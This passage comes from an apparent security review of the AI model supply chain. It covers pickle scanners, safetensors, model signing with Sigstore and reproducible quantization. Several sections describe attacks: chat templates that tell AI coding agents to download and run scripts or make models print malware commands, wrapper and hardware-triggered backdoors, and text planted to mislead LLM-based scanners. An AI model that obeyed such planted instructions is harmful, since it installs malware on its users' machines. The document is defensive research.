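Scanners also raise false alarms. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, inspected the files of 706 Hugging Face models by hand, found nothing malicious, and then ran scanners on them. PickleScan flagged 177 models (25.1%). Fickling flagged almost every model it could scan, because its default list permits only a few built-in functions and omits the machine-learning libraries that models normally need.

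The 706 included all 21 recent popular models that Hugging Face's own scan had labelled "unsafe". Most were versions of YOLO. They use `getattr`, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. An attacker can also use it as one step in an attack, so a scanner that checks only the function's name cannot tell the two uses apart.

Such error rates matter because malicious models are rare. If one file in 1,000 is malicious and a scanner flags a quarter of the harmless ones, it raises about 250 false alarms for each malicious file. Reviewers who have dismissed that many false alarms are likely to dismiss a real warning too.

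Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that checks how a file uses each function. It works through the pickle program without running the risky steps, extracts the parts that involve unusual functions, and uses a language model to classify whether they look like a normal part of rebuilding the model. In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO detected every malicious file and raised about seven false alarms per run. ModelScan, the best existing scanner by overall score, failed to finish on a fifth of the files and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones it did scan.

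DITTO's results depend heavily on which language model does the judging. When the researchers switched from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. One such attempt by the researchers failed, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. DITTO could save reviewers a lot of work, but because it relies on a language model's judgement, it can't guarantee that a file is safe.

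A scanner may also give no verdict. *BEYOND F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three scanners at eBay on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, grouped into 135 families known to be malicious or harmless. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 families (49.6%). It failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious families. A company whose system admits any file that doesn't trigger a warning would have let all 48 through. Anyone who uses a scanner as a gate should therefore treat an unfinished scan as a failure.

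ModelAudit, another scanner in the test, classified every family and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. A company that followed its warnings would have rejected nearly everything. Running all three scanners together caught no more malicious families than ModelAudit alone and removed no false alarms. These results make ModelAudit look worse than it is, because many of the harmless files used custom loading steps that a cautious reviewer would want to know about.

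### Safetensors

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to avoid the problem. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor in JSON, a simple text format for data. The raw numbers follow. The loading software can check each tensor's declared shape and number type against the space it takes up in the file. For example, a tensor with two rows and three columns of 16-bit numbers should take up 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes. The software then copies the numbers into memory or reads them directly from disk.

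The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loading software needs no list of permitted functions. Loading the weights does not run code supplied by the file, provided the loading software has no bug that a malformed file could exploit. Such bugs are less likely because the header is much simpler than a pickle program, and its size is limited to 100 MB.

Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the safetensors library. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. The audit also found that missing checks allowed a file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this. The library is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the audit, adds that nobody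 can prove the absence of flaws. The case for safetensors is still strong because the format contains so little to attack.

Model makers seem to be moving away from pickle. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 9.3% of them. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9%, but their sample also included older repositories and they identified formats by file extension alone, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that new models use pickle much less. Safetensors is already the default on Hugging Face's hub. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced in April that the foundation would host the project and that the project's developers were working with the PyTorch team on using the format within PyTorch.

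Pickle files often remain after a model is converted to safetensors. Many repositories keep one for older software, and Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. Safetensors protects a team from hidden code only if the team's software never opens these pickle files.

OpenSSF's *pyscg-0023*, part of the open-source security group's guide for Python programmers, advises using pickle only where no text-based alternative exists. Model weights are too large to store as text, but safetensors gives a similar benefit by storing them as plain data. A purchaser can require that the supplier deliver all weights in safetensors and that the server load no pickle files, both of which are easy to check.

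### Code that comes with the weights

Safetensors protects the loading of weights, but it doesn't stop code that comes with the model from running. In 2026 researchers found several flaws in `trust_remote_code`, the option in Hugging Face's libraries meant to block such code unless the user allows it.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, has about seven million downloads a month. Zafran Security found three flaws that let a crafted repository run code without the user's permission. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so it could load code it hadn't checked. The format of the weights made no difference. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported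 a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged.

On 1 September, CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported a less serious flaw in Transformers. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes how versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved a Python file from the repository before asking the user for consent. The library did not run the file without permission, but the file stayed on disk even if the user refused. Where several jobs share the same storage, a later job set to trust its model might run the leftover code. Hugging Face had not released a fix when CERT/CC published the note.

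PyTorch's `torch.hub` fetches models together with their code. Before version 2.11, it ran code from unknown repositories by default after showing only a warning. According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, it now prompts the user to confirm first. This is an improvement, but a weak defence if the user cannot judge the code.

Chat templates can cause harm even though no unwanted code runs during loading. Fogel and colleagues had shown in an experiment that a template can hide a backdoor, and in November 2026 the security firm malspark found criminals using the idea. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the template made the model begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted that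 command into a Windows terminal would install malware the attacker had attached to the end of the model file. The other three models' templates contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

Five repositories in over three million is a tiny share, although a scan finds only what its makers know to look for. Antivirus software and pickle scanners flagged none of the five, because a GGUF file contains no pickle program and these templates acted through the model's answers. A deployer can avoid this attack by using a template that its own staff have reviewed instead of the one in the file, and by not letting an AI agent run commands on a machine that holds real accounts.

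Reviewing a repository once may not be enough. The account behind the two models with attached malware first uploaded them with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. A deployer who read the templates before that date would have found nothing wrong, but would have received the harmful version under the same name if it downloaded the model again afterwards. The deployer therefore has to pin the exact version it reviewed, using hashes or a signature that covers the whole repository.

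## Signing models and recording where they came from

Deployers can check models from many makers with one tool only if the makers use a common signature format. The main candidate is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing tool on 4 April 2025. The format followed in June as a separate specification, so that programmers can write compatible tools in other languages.

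### One signature for many files

A maker could sign every file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid. OMS uses one signature for the whole model:

1. The tool computes a hash of each file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of the files' paths and hashes.
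3. It signs the manifest. Nobody can then change, add or delete an entry without making the signature invalid.
4. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them, such as a certificate, in a single file called a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software.

Signing doesn't change the model's files, and the bundle is distributed with them. To verify the model, the deployer gives the tool the folder, the bundle and the expected signer's identity or key. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

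This example uses a toy model with three files, each containing one word instead of real data. The table gives the first eight digits of each file's SHA-256 hash.

| File | Signed manifest | Folder after an edit | Folder after an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | 2cf24dba |
| `tokenizer.json` | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | ba7816bf |
| `model.safetensors` | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 |
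| `chat_template.jinja` | not listed | absent | 2c26b46b |
| Result | | fails | fails by default |

In the edited folder, an attacker changed "hello" to "Hello" in the configuration file, so the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The attacker could update the manifest too, but would then need the maker's key to sign it again.

The added file is harder to detect because the three signed files are intact. A tool that checked only the listed files would accept the folder, and the serving software might then use the attacker's chat template. The OMS tool detects the extra file because it makes a new manifest of the whole folder. NVIDIA uses the same format for packages of instructions for AI agents, and its *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states that strict verification should fail if someone adds files after signing.

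Users can switch this protection off with an option that ignores files not in the manifest, which was added in version 1.1.0 of the tool in October 2025, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. With that option on, the toy model with the extra template would pass. NVIDIA recommends strict checks for production unless there is a documented reason to allow unsigned additions.

A maker can leave files out when signing. An example in the documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* excludes `README.md` and any Git files. Since version 1.1.0, the bundle has recorded these exclusions, and the tool can skip the same files automatically during verification. Excluding a read-me file is harmless, but a deployer should check the list of exclusions, because an attacker could alter an excluded configuration file without causing an error.

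The tool has had at least one serious bug. In version 1.0.0, the command-line program reported success even when verification had failed, so an automated system that relied on its result would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Keyless signing and the public log

A maker who signs with an ordinary key has to keep it secret for years. A thief who copies the key can sign models on a private computer, and the maker may never find out. Sigstore recommends a method called keyless signing, which does use a key, but only for a few minutes:

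1. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated job can identify itself through its build service instead.
2. The tool creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the login.
3. The tool signs the manifest and discards the secret key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, and the tool saves proof of the entry in the bundle.

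The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains usable because the log entry shows that the certificate was valid when the model was signed. The maker has no long-term key to lose. An attacker who takes over the maker's account can still obtain a certificate, so the login needs strong protection.

The log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains. A change to any entry would change the root. This structure, a Merkle tree, also allows a short proof that an entry is present. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree.

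An employee who secretly signed a model in the company's name would leave an entry in the public log, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises makers to monitor the log for entries under their own identities. If they don't, the false signature will pass every check until somebody notices it another way.

The format also accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, since many organisations already use them. A deployer who checks a signature made with one of these gets the same protection against altered files but cannot look up what else the key has signed.

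### What a valid signature leaves open

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore, and IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. If the check passes, whoever controlled that identity at the time of signing approved files with the same hashes as the user's copy. To rely on this result, the deployer has to trust Sigstore's certificate authority and IBM's login system.

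A signature check protects a deployer only if the expected identity is the right one. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, notes that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta, their developer. The owner of another account could sign a malicious copy with a genuine login, and the check would succeed for a deployer who took the expected identity from that account's page.

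The procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has a similar weakness. Users download the certificate from the same online service as the model and its signature, so an attacker in control of that service could replace all three. A deployer can reduce this risk by saving a copy of the certificate, confirming it through another channel and using that copy from then on.

A signature also doesn't show that a model is the latest version. A compromised hub could offer an old release with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model, but this is true only if the customer checks the signature and refuses unsigned models.

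Insiders can tamper with a model before anyone signs it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models. If the maker signs only at publication, the signature will cover the sabotaged version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at release, which exposes changes made in between but not sabotage during training.

Files outside the manifest are another gap. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left models' weights unchanged but altered the wrapper (a script that prepares requests and formats answers) and a settings file it reads. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings file contained hashes. When the marker matched the hashes, the wrapper changed the model's answer, for example by adding a banner.

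Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen models and examined defences in detail on five. Without a defence, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. When signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or settings, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. Partial signing probably didn't cause the drop, because the signature check didn't cover the files that altered the output. The researchers attribute rates below 100% to the way answers are formatted, parsed and filtered.

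A signature over the full set of files blocks this attack unless the attacker is the signer. If a company keeps its wrapper in its own code repository, the model maker's signature cannot cover it, and the company has to sign the complete deployment itself. The attack is harder to carry out than the chat-template backdoors described earlier, because it needs a secret key in the victim's environment when the model runs.

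### Records of how a model was made

A signature identifies who approved a model, but a deployer may also want to know what went into it. For this, CoSAI recommends signed claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The property might be that the model came from a certain training process or reached a certain score on a test. The signature makes the claim's author accountable, but it doesn't prove the claim, because a trusted author can sign a mistake. CoSAI therefore goes too far when it tells consumers that they can believe a claim once its signature proves valid.

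Many of these claims use the in-toto format. An in-toto statement contains the names and hashes of one or more files, the type of claim, and the claim itself. OMS manifests also use this format, so the same software can read both a signature and a statement about how the model was built.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for records of the build process. Google (2023) proposed using it for models because users cannot learn everything about a model from its signature alone. A SLSA record can identify the system that built a file and the code and data used. At the higher levels, the build service signs the record, so the developer cannot simply write one by hand. The service's signature is less helpful for large models, because their makers often train them on their own computers and so control the build service too. A signed record can still expose a lone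 employee who bypasses the normal process.

A bill of materials lists a product's parts, which for a model can include the base model, datasets and software packages. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two common formats. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif criticises both for recording a model's history without cryptographic verification. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says that files in SPDX version 2.3 are unsigned, so an attacker can change even the checksums in them. A maker can fix this by signing the file separately.

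C2PA, a coalition best known for labels that show the origin of photographs, has adapted its format to models. A model's maker signs a list of its "ingredients", each with a hash. For a fine-tuned model, the ingredients are the base model and the fine-tuning data. If the hospital published its letter sorter, the record could list the original language model and the file of old letters.

Hashing the letters would prevent the hospital from later substituting a different set without changing the record. It would not prove that the hospital trained the sorter on them. The same problem affects many other fields in these records:

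| Field | What an outsider can check | What remains the maker's word |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a model file | Whether the file matches | Nothing, if the hash comes from a signed record |
| Signer and time | The certificate and log entry | Whether the account's owner was in control |
| Build service and source code | The build service's signature, and the code if it is public | What happened, if the maker runs the build service |
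| Base model | Its own hash and signature | That the new model started from it |
| Training data | Whether a dataset matches the hash, given access to it | That the maker used this dataset and no other |
| Test score | The result, by repeating the test | The score, if the test is private |
| Absence of personal data | Very little without the training data | Nearly all of it |

The base-model row matters for quantized copies because the original maker's signature does not cover the new weights, and anyone who publishes a copy can name any model as its source.

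Good records are still useful after an incident. GUAC, another OpenSSF project, collects signed records and maps the connections between them. If a company discovers that a dataset contains poisoned examples, it can look up every model whose record lists that dataset, but it will miss models whose makers left the dataset out of the record.

Developers have not settled how these records should relate to the model's signature. Claims accumulate over time, such as when somebody scans a model a year after release. Each new claim invalidates the signature if the signature covers the file that holds the claims, but leaving that file uncovered lets an attacker delete an inconvenient claim unnoticed. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a proposal on the project's GitHub page, ralphbean favours keeping claims separate and letting each deployer decide which ones to require. A draft change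 to the tool along these lines stalled in April 2026 while the developers waited for a general rule on excluded files.

By July the working group was planning to combine signatures and claims in a single file for version 2. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but Maruseac acknowledged that someone could delete a line. The best protection would be for the deployer to keep a list of required claims, so that a model missing one would fail the check.

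### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, shortly before version 1.0 of the tool. Each model's page shows a "Signed" badge. NVIDIA's ready-made containers for running models automatically compare downloaded files with checksums, but customers have to check the signature separately, and many will probably rely on the automatic check alone.

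Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists, has also been adding signatures. OpenSSF describes a process in which Kaggle's software signs a model during upload and Kaggle's servers verify the result. This protects against changes made after the upload, but not against any the uploader made beforehand. IBM still labels its signatures experimental.

No one appears to have published a count of how many Hugging Face models are signed, or how many users check the signatures. The GitHub study of flagged models, described earlier, suggests that checks are rare, at least among developers who use flagged models.

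PyTorch could make checking routine by refusing to load a model with an invalid signature, but in July 2026 Maruseac still described this as a future possibility. The signing tool leaves it to users to enforce verification, so Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks models at deployment on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

### Checking large models quickly

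The best time to check a model is just before use, because an attacker may alter the file after an earlier check. But repeated checks take time. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. Some servers also copy weights directly from storage into GPU memory, so they never pass through the CPU.

The Sentry system hashes a model's weights on the GPU after they arrive there. An ordinary hash function processes data in order, so it cannot make good use of a GPU's thousands of parallel threads. Sentry divides the data into blocks, hashes them in parallel and combines the results using either a Merkle tree or lattice hashing.

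Lattice hashing adds the blocks' hashes together and keeps only a remainder. In a toy version with single-digit hashes, blocks that hash to 7, 5 and 6 add up to 18, and the final hash is the last digit, 8. If the second block's hash changes from 5 to 9, the software subtracts 5 from 8 and adds 9 to get 12, so the final hash becomes 2. It doesn't need to read the other blocks again, which helps when fine-tuning changes only a few layers. Sentry uses long lists of numbers instead of single digits, and includes each block's position in its hash so that an attacker cannot rearrange the blocks without changing the final hash.

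Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as the researchers' CPU baseline for models and up to 180 times as fast for datasets. If the best speed-up applied to GPT2-XL, 26 seconds would become about a tenth of a second. This would make it practical for a cloud company that constantly loads models to check each one every time, though a hospital that starts its server once a week would gain little.

Sentry protects against tampering until the weights enter GPU memory. It assumes that the machine running the check is secure, and a single check cannot catch bits that flip afterwards. During signing, Sentry copies the secret key into GPU memory, which is a risk for a model maker who shares the GPU with other customers, given the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs.

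### PyTorch's own packages

A team that signs its models still has to trust PyTorch, its add-ons and the signing tool itself, which most people install from PyPI. NVIDIA advises users to install the signing tool with pip, Python's standard installer, in hash-checking mode. In this mode, pip refuses any package whose hash differs from one the team has recorded. If users had recorded the hash of the genuine torchtriton, pip would have rejected the malicious copy in December 2022. But the victims used nightly builds, which would have required them to record new hashes every day, and few people do that.

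Since November 2024, PyPI has accepted attestations, which use Sigstore to link a package to the code repository and automated workflow that produced it. They would have helped in the torchtriton attack only if the installer had been given the expected repository, and it had only the package's name. Pip did not check attestations when PyPI introduced them.

The following month, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, the package for recent versions of YOLO. They produced two by tampering with the project's automated workflow, so those versions had valid attestations. They uploaded the other two with a stolen access token, and these had none. A rule requiring attestations would have stopped only the two uploaded with the token.

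In May 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found fake packages on PyPI that claimed to be tools for Alibaba's AI services. PyTorch model files in the packages contained hidden code that steals information. An attestation would not have made these packages safe, since anyone can publish an attested package from their own repository.

Attestations might have exposed the two malicious PyTorch Lightning versions of April 2026, depending on how the attacker uploaded them, which the maker's advisory did not establish. A team that had pinned an earlier version and recorded its hash would have received neither malicious version.

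## Checking converted and quantized copies of a model

A deployer who checks the signature on a model's original weights often runs a different file, such as a quantized copy. A model with eight billion weights takes about 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is too much for many graphics cards. A typical 4-bit copy takes about 5 GB and runs on a good laptop. Many of these copies are GGUF files, which people run with the open-source program llama.cpp or tools built on it.

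### Why the original signature does not cover the copy

Quantization software divides a model's weights into small blocks, gives each block a scale, and stores each weight as a small whole number called a code. For example, a block might contain the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.48 and 0.70. With a scale of 0.1, the codes are 1, −3, 5 and 7, and llama.cpp later multiplies them by the scale to get 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. These are close to the original weights, but the quantized file contains different bytes, so its hash doesn't match any in the maker's signed manifest.

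Whoever made the copy can sign it, but the signature shows only where the copy came from, not that it was converted faithfully. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy.

Moving weights from pickle to safetensors doesn't change any of the numbers, so a deployer can check the conversion by comparing the two files tensor by tensor for exact equality. Quantization does change the numbers, so the deployer has to repeat the conversion and see whether the result has the same hash. Software developers already check ordinary programs this way, a practice called reproducible builds. In one release of Debian Linux, over 96% of packages come out identical when rebuilt.

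### Why honest conversions can differ

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions, as in the earlier example with 10²⁰, but the numbers don't have to be that large. Take a machine that rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- From left to right, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- If the machine adds the small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

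Real processors keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time and the same thing happens in the last digits.

The result also depends on how many times the processor rounds. Many processors can calculate a × b + c in one fused step that rounds once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. On the three-digit machine, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 in a fused step but 0 in separate steps, because the product 1.0201 is first rounded to 1.02. The compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, determines which version runs.

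Such differences can change a quantized file because llama.cpp tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and that can change the block's codes. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple computer with an arm64 processor and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. With the default settings, the two machines produced different files in three of the four formats tested. Each machine produced the same file every time, so the differences came from the setup, not chance.

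Switching off the fused step made all four formats identical on both machines. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 0.06%, which is within measurement error. A proposal to switch off the fused step by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### What popular repositories disclose

To find out how many published copies an outsider could check, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. The researchers chose one file from each and looked for four things:

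- the full-precision weights;
- the version of the conversion software;
- the calibration file, if the publisher used one, which records how much each weight matters on sample text;
- the build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor.

None of the 198 repositories disclosed all four. This does not mean that nobody could reproduce the files. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The researchers also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, the processor or the setting for fused steps.

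Most of the other material is available. For 148 repositories (74.7%), an outsider could get both the full-precision weights and any calibration file. This figure is an upper bound because, for fine-tuned models, it counts the base model's weights, which are not the ones the publisher quantized. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must supply a full-precision GGUF file.

### Repeating the conversion

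Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each model. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one. They then supplied two settings missing from the cards: whether the compiler used fused steps, and the exact number format of each tensor. They needed the tensor formats because the publisher had stored some tensors with more bits than the standard recipe for "Q4_K_M", the 4-bit format named on the card. A verifier can read each tensor's format from the header of the published file.

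| Files | Match from the card alone | Match on x86 with both settings | Match on arm64 with both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, 4-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, 8-bit | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A match here means all the tensor data are identical bit for bit. The comparison excludes the metadata, where the software records local file paths.

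The two 8-bit files that failed only on arm64 each had one tensor that didn't match. It contained blocks of all zeros, which the two processors stored as different codes for the same values. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 file came from an older llama.cpp release that tailors its compiled code to the builder's processor. None of the researchers' six setups reproduced the file, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. Nothing suggests tampering with this file, so a failed match is weak evidence of tampering when the environment is unknown.

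All four repositories belong to one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most, so other publishers' files would probably be harder to reproduce. The method also worked on a model from a different family, bartowski's 4-bit copy of an IBM Granite model. The researchers matched 263 of its 363 tensors using the model card alone, and all 363 once they supplied the number formats.

The calibration file was another obstacle. For one model, Liu and Tsai used the same sample text and software release as the publisher, but none of the 186 entries they calculated exactly matched the published one. The typical difference was only about 1 part in 18,000, yet quantizing with the recalculated file changed 141 of 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release the calibration file itself, not just the sample text.

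For another model, the researchers started from the maker's safetensors files and exactly reproduced the publisher's full-precision GGUF file. A deployer could therefore, in principle, start from weights the maker has signed and check each step from there to the copy on the server.

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model sign a manifest listing the hash of the source weights, the number formats, the calibration file, the build environment and other parts such as the chat template. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. Most of the tools this requires already exist. ggufpacker packages conversions so others can repeat them exactly, and SLSA records have fields that could hold the extra details.

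Even a perfect match would leave some attacks undetected. If the original weights are malicious, a faithful copy will be too. Attackers can also prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. A converter could also choose a calibration file that helps an attack, and the manifest would show which file the converter used but not whether it was harmless. The study covers only llama.cpp's conversion on CPUs. Methods that quantize on a GPU, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not be exactly repeatable.

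### Exact matches and tolerances

A verifier who can't reproduce the build environment might accept a copy that is close but not identical to the expected one. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering this could hide in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Between two honest builds, about 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. An attacker who changes a 4-bit code by one step typically moves the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about twenty times as much.

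Given this gap, a verifier could count the weights that differ by more than 0.1, but honest conversions also produce some differences that large. Across the five pairs of environments used to set the limit on this count, up to 0.19% of weights differed by more than 0.1, and the verifier has to allow that many to avoid accusing honest converters. An attacker could then make almost two million one-step changes at random places without failing the test. If the verifier has to allow for more environments, the limit goes up and the attacker can change more.

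A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. The researchers altered only the weights that represent a single word in the model's vocabulary, and kept every change below 0.1. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts and passed all the statistical tests in the study. A tolerance limits the number and size of the changes, but it is a poor guide to how much harm they can do.

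If untampered builds always produce the same file, the verifier needs no tolerance, and any altered weight changes the hash. Checking a random sample of the file is a poor substitute. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 blocks, the verifier has to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one block is altered, the same chance requires checking 95% of the file.

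### What PyTorch's deterministic settings promise

Deployers may also want to compare outputs, for instance to confirm that the production server's outputs match those from testing. The outputs may differ even if the model file is identical, because GPUs add numbers in different orders.

PyTorch has a setting for this, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. Its documentation page, *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, defines a deterministic algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. With the setting on, PyTorch uses such algorithms where it has them and stops with an error if an operation is known to have none. A milder option only warns the user, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) explains that some routines for attention, a core step in language models, still run non-deterministic code under it. The error is therefore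 the better option for a team that needs repeatable results.

Besides using the setting, the team has to fix the seeds of its random number generators and turn off a feature that times several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest, since the fastest version can change between runs.

PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. After an upgrade, a model's outputs may therefore no longer match old test outputs exactly, even though nothing is wrong. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that the documentation for cuDNN, an NVIDIA library that PyTorch uses for some GPU operations, does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across chip designs. Attackers can exploit such differences. *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware*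 (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a demonstration in which identical weights behaved differently on different hardware.

Batching can also change a model's output. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that an item's result in a batch may differ from its result alone. The hospital's model might therefore give slightly different outputs for the same letter at a busy time. The deterministic setting doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees the same output only for the same input, and a larger batch is a different input.

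### Batch-invariant inference

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changing batch sizes as the main reason language-model servers give varying answers. The company asked a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always having it choose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

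GPU routines usually split up a sum in whichever way is fastest for the batch size, so the order of additions changes with the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab replaced them with batch-invariant routines, which use the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the new routines and 42 seconds after some improvements.

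Other developers soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% when SGLang, a program for serving language models, runs in deterministic mode, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, another serving program, also has the feature, but its *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels it as beta.

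The slowdown can be much larger on a busy server. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran eleven requests together and generated 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in fixed-size batches and goes back if a token differs. More than half of the requests never had to go back.

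In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that batch-invariant routines cut the text a server could produce by up to 74%. They kept the standard routines and fixed the batch size instead. Their system processes each prompt separately, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries while it generates the answers. It produced 15% to 324% more text than the batch-invariant method. This makes repeatable answers more practical for everyday use, but they are guaranteed to repeat only on the same hardware and software versions.

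Getting identical results on different GPUs is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that fixes the order of additions for each size of calculation and avoids the specialised circuits whose rounding varies between GPU generations. In seven test cases, it gave identical bits on three types of NVIDIA GPU. An earlier method, LayerCast, uses more precise arithmetic so that differences are usually too small to change a word, but it never gave identical bits on all three GPUs in the same seven cases. The new method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only the linear layers, which do most of the calculation, so attention and some smaller steps could still differ.

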